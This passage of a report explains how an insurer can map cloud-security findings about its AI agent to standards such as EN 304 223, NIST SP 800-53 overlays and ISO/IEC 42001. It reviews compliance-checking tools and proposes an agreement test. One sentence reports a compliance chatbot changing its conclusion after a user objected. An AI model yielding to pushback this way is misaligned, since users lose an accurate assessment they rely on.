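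The figures don't show that SEUXDR complies with the Act. Koutidis and colleagues count 27 objectives as "addressed" without reporting how many the product fully meets, and 15 others remain. The declaration of conformity was still awaiting legal review. No outside auditor had checked the work, the rehearsal used an invented case, and the engineers reported their own timings. The project covers only one product from one company, whose staff helped write the paper and build the compliance tool it describes.

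The severity labels wouldn't have helped the engineers much to prioritise their work, since 26 of the 30 risks were rated high or critical. The tool's map of the project contains 1,775 links between assets, risks, controls, policies and objectives. A reviewer would struggle to check that many individually, so the map could look complete and still contain weak links.

The rehearsal is the easiest part for the insurer to copy. The team could pretend that an attacker had used F4 to get 200 customers' medical letters, then see whether it could identify those customers and file both the DORA and GDPR reports on time. With the logs off, it probably couldn't identify the customers.

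## Carrying a mapping to other standards and testing it

An auditor or customer outside Europe may ask the insurer about a standard other than EN 304 223. The team could map its six findings from scratch, or it could link the provisions it has already mapped to similar requirements in the other standard. Linking is quicker, but a mistake in one link carries over into every standard that depends on it.

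### Control sets outside European law

A control is a safeguard that a standard or framework calls for. NIST is preparing two sets of controls for AI. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a general list of security outcomes, to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft, which was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the outcomes as flexible enough for both new and mature security programmes. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026.

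The other set is a series of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An overlay selects controls from this catalogue for one kind of system and adds guidance. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In an outline from January, NIST (2026) moved the target to between April and June 2026. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only a concept paper and that outline. The volume on agents is the last of five, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

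An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's older documents keep their titles, so a search needs to include both terms.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gives a short specification for each control, followed by the steps an auditor should take.

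ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, call certification the strongest available sign of due diligence, but note that certification covers governance rather than technical evidence. ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats specific to AI.

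| Control set | What counts as a control | How closely a cloud finding fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | A security outcome | Loosely, because many settings contribute to one outcome |
| SP 800-53 and its AI overlays | A specific safeguard, with guidance for AI | Closely for access, logging and patching |
| AI Controls Matrix | A specification with audit steps | Closely for technical controls, loosely for policies |
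| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management procedure or supporting safeguard | Mostly indirectly, as a sign that a procedure isn't working |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on a type of threat | As a reason to act, not as a breach |

### Tracing the over-broad role

F3, the role that can read every database, shows how these sets differ. In SP 800-53 it falls under control AC-6, least privilege, which requires the organisation to allow users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The insurer has a list of what its agent needs, so it can show that F3 breaches AC-6 without mentioning AI.

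The draft overlay keeps the wording of AC-6 and changes only the accompanying discussion. Its guidance lists "users, services, models, and pipelines" as holders of access rights and applies throughout the system's life. An assessor would therefore find it hard to argue that a model's permissions fall outside AC-6. But this overlay is for predictive AI, and its examples are equipment maintenance and screening job applicants. The insurer's agent belongs in the volume that NIST plans to release last.

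NIST also intends each overlay entry to cite an attack from its 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue that has the same title but focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. If the final version changes the attack numbers, anyone who copied the old ones will have to check them.

The AI Controls Matrix adds instructions for the auditor. Under AIS-08, which covers API security, auditors review access policies and the scope of access tokens. AIS-04, on software development, includes least privilege for tokens. Neither control is mainly about service roles, so a closer match is probably IAM-05, the least-privilege control in the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, on which the AI matrix builds. The June guidelines are for companies that provide cloud infrastructure, but the insurer is a customer of one, so it should use the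 audit steps written for its own role.

### Types of relationship between requirements

A link between two requirements doesn't show how much they have in common, so NIST's 2024 report on mapping standards, IR 8477, defines five types of relationship. The mapper treats each requirement as a set of demands and states which type describes how requirement A relates to requirement B.

| A's relationship to B | Meaning | What a breach of A shows about B |
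|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both make the same demands | A breach of B too |
| Subset | B includes all of A and more | A breach of B too |
| Superset | A includes all of B and more | Nothing until someone compares the finding with B |
| Intersecting | They share some demands, and each has others | Nothing until someone compares the finding with B |
| None | They share no demands | Nothing |

If standard A is a subset of standard B, a company that meets B also meets A, but the reverse may not be true.

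The European provision on AI permissions, 5.1.2-6, intersects with AC-6 because both limit what an AI system may access. They differ in that 5.1.2-6 also requires a risk assessment of those permissions, while AC-6 also covers human users' accounts, such as a clerk's. Finding F3 breaches the limit on AI access, so it breaches both. A missing risk assessment would breach only 5.1.2-6.

Some published mappings use fewer categories. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) rates coverage as full, partial or none, with a justification and a gap analysis for each control. "Partial" could mean either a superset or an intersection, so readers need the gap analysis to tell which. The mapping dates from July 2025, a year before the EU amended the Act.

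### Why links can't simply be joined

Two correct links can produce a false one when a team joins them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues publish a table that links articles of the AI Act to controls in ISO/IEC 42001. They link Article 12, on logging, and Article 11, on technical documentation, to the same control, which they call "activity records". In simplified form, the demands are:

| Requirement | Event logs | Technical documents |
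|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Yes | No |
| Activity records | Yes | Yes |
| Article 11 | No | Yes |

The control overlaps with Article 12 because both require logs, and with Article 11 because both require documents. Articles 11 and 12 have no requirement in common in this table. If the insurer's agent were high-risk, software that started from F5, the disabled logs, and followed both links would report a breach of the documentation duty even if every document were complete.

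The control number in the published table also appears to be wrong. In ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, A.6.2.7 covers technical documentation, and A.6.2.8 covers event logs. Using the correct numbers would remove the false link.

The relationship types show which links a team can join safely:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
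| Intersecting | Subset | They share at least one demand |
| Subset | Superset | They may share nothing |
| Intersecting | Intersecting | They may share nothing |

The team can conclude that a breach of A is also a breach of C only in the first row. In the other cases, it can use the joined links to find requirements worth reading, but it still has to compare the finding with the text of C.

### A public bucket and Article 10

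*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ties each automated check to one internal control and that control to several frameworks, so a single failed check can count against all of them. The researchers ran it on 6 April 2026 against eight services used by one financial company. It flagged a public, unencrypted storage bucket called "acme-dev-scratch" as a violation of Article 10 of the AI Act.

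Article 10 concerns the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Four things would have to be true for the bucket to breach it:

- The company is the provider of a high-risk system.
- The bucket holds training, validation or test data for that system.
- Article 10 already applies to the system.
- Public access violates something that Article 10 requires.

Article 10 did not yet apply in April 2026, and the EU has since postponed it.

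The requirement is also a poor fit. Article 10 mostly covers how an organisation collects and prepares data, whether the data represents the people affected, and whether it contains bias. Letting strangers read a file doesn't affect any of these, although letting them write to it might. As the Act stood in April, Article 10 also required strong security for sensitive personal data used to detect bias, so exposing such data would have been a clearer breach.

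Bandara and colleagues don't state what the bucket contained. Their software reads settings rather than file contents, so someone would have had to specify that the bucket held training data. The bucket's name suggests it held a developer's temporary files. The finding is a serious security problem either way, but the evidence doesn't support the legal conclusion.

Another link in the same results is harder to defend. The software found email addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers in the logs of AI applications and reported a violation of Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and intervene. Personal data in a log is normally a matter for data protection law.

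The run shows that software can collect evidence from eight services and attach framework references to it, but nobody compared those references with an expert's judgement. The table of results lists five critical findings but gives the total as four. The most useful result was the discovery of a custom model in production that was missing from the company's register of AI systems, and this needed no legal interpretation.

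### How well compliance checkers cover the AI Act

Many companies will first encounter automated compliance as a free online questionnaire. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) selected 12 compliance checkers from an initial 45. They tested the eight questionnaire-based tools on six invented AI systems, including a recruitment tool and a spam filter, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered.

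| Part of the AI Act | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Data governance (Article 10) | 5 |
| Logging (Article 12) | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 |

The tools were better at sorting systems into risk classes than at checking the duties that follow. None of the eight questionnaire tools covered Article 15, and none of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classed a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its conclusion after the user objected.

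The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word that signalled doubt or a condition. Some caution is right when the answer depends on missing facts, but the reports often did not identify those facts.

Tao and colleagues measured coverage rather than legal accuracy because they had no agreed set of correct answers. Two people coded the tools and settled their differences by discussion, without calculating how often they had agreed. Some of the tools also offer only a risk classification, so counting the omission of Article 15 as a failure is harsh. A user could mistake a "not high-risk" result or a short list of duties for proof that a system is secure.

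### Machine-readable evidence

Another problem is that evidence about AI systems comes in incompatible formats. OSCAL is NIST's format for storing security controls and test results as structured files, and FedRAMP already requires it for cloud services. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues extend it with 16 properties for AI, including the metric to calculate, the pass mark, the reason for choosing it, and whether a failure should stop training.

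The format was tested on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. The credit model used a public dataset of 1,000 people. Four of its five controls passed. The other failed because the ratio between the rates of favourable outcomes for two age groups was 0.286, below the pass mark of 0.50. The software then added the failure to a list of repairs.

One of the four passes is doubtful. The results table gives the ratio between men and women as 0.818, just above the pass mark of 0.80. But the rates in the text, 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

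The researchers checked their result files against NIST's official template. This check shows that the files have the right structure, but not that the numbers or legal references are correct. For example, the researchers place the medical imaging system under point 5(a) of the AI Act's Annex III, which covers public benefits and services, although AI in medical devices normally becomes high-risk through Annex I.

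The 16 properties also don't include the type of relationship between a control and a requirement, so a team would have to add it. The software collects evidence while a model trains or runs but doesn't read cloud permissions, so it wouldn't show that every identity can write to the insurer's bucket (F2). It does record digital fingerprints of the training files, so the insurer could detect tampering by comparing them with those from an earlier, trusted run.

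The test covered only two systems, and neither was a language model or an agent. The lead researcher also founded the company that maintains the software.

### How accurately language models find the right gap

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from the travel technology company Amadeus, tests software on a task close to mapping. The software reads a company's answers to a questionnaire about the AI Act and identifies what is missing. The test used 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had found 37 gaps, such as a log kept for too short a time.

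GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, always identified the right general area, such as logging or human oversight. It did much worse at naming the exact gap. A system that combined fixed rules with a language model did better. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Gaps reported | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | 53 | 24 | 29 | 13 |
| Rules and a language model | 40 | 32 | 8 | 5 |

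The difference matters for F5 because disabled logs and logs deleted too early both fall under "logging" but breach different requirements and need different fixes.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better. The researchers used questionnaire answers rather than cloud findings, and none of the gaps concerned data governance. They didn't formally measure how often their two experts agreed, so some of the answers marked wrong may be ones experts would disagree about.

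### What to automate

Automation makes sense because people can't recheck hundreds of links after each change to a cloud account, but software can repeat the same checks every day. NIST also sees a role for AI here. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) reports that the agency's draft guide covers using AI for analysis, profiles and risk governance under the CSF.

The case against it is that a polished result can hide a weak link. Bandara and colleagues' software can publish a page for customers that summarises only the controls that passed, so they wouldn't learn about the public bucket. Tao and colleagues warn that an early mistake can also affect which safeguards a company builds and which evidence it keeps.

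Wrongly reporting a pass does more harm than wrongly reporting a breach, because F3 may stay open until an attacker uses it, while a false alarm takes someone an hour to check. The insurer can therefore let software open a review without approval, but require a person to approve any pass before it goes to an auditor or customer. This works only if false alarms are rare enough that people keep reading them. At GPT-4o's rate in the Amadeus test, more than half of the reviews would be wasted.

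### A test the team can run

The insurer can measure the quality of its mapping with two people and a few days of work.

1. Choose 100 pairs, each made up of one finding and one requirement. Include some pairs that the current mapping links and some that it doesn't, or the test will miss omitted links.
2. Give both people the finding, the full text of the requirement and the same written rules. Hide the existing mapping and any AI suggestions.
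3. Have each person decide alone whether the finding is evidence of a breach, and note the words that settled it.
4. Calculate their agreement.
5. Have them discuss each difference, with a third person to decide if necessary. Record the answer and the reason, and keep the original answers.
6. Add the reasons to the written rules, then repeat the test with new pairs.

Suppose the results look like this:

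| | Second person links | Second person doesn't link |
|---|---|---|
| First person links | 12 | 6 |
| First person doesn't link | 6 | 76 |

They agree on 88 pairs out of 100, which sounds high. But most pairs have no link, so two people would often agree by chance. Each person linked 18% of the pairs. If they had chosen those pairs at random, they would have agreed on about 0.18² + 0.82², or 70%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

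κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or about 0.59 with unrounded inputs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 95% confidence interval is wide with 100 pairs, at roughly 0.38 to 0.81, and would narrow to about 0.49 to 0.70 with 400. Kappa also depends on the share of linked pairs in the sample, so the team should keep that share the same when it repeats the test.

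The reasons for disagreement are more useful than the score. If the two people disagree about whether the scan alone proves that F3 breaches 5.1.2-6, they can add a rule that the file must also include the list of needed permissions, and apply it to every similar finding.

Both people could agree and still be wrong, for example if they both follow the doubtful cross-reference in EN 304 223 and map F2 to the supply chain clause. Someone with legal or audit experience should review the links the insurer plans to rely on in public. The team can then compare the software's links with the settled answers, counting false links and missed links separately.

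The team should also test the software itself. In an isolated account, it can create a role with one excess permission, confirm that the right requirement fails, then remove the permission and confirm that the requirement passes.
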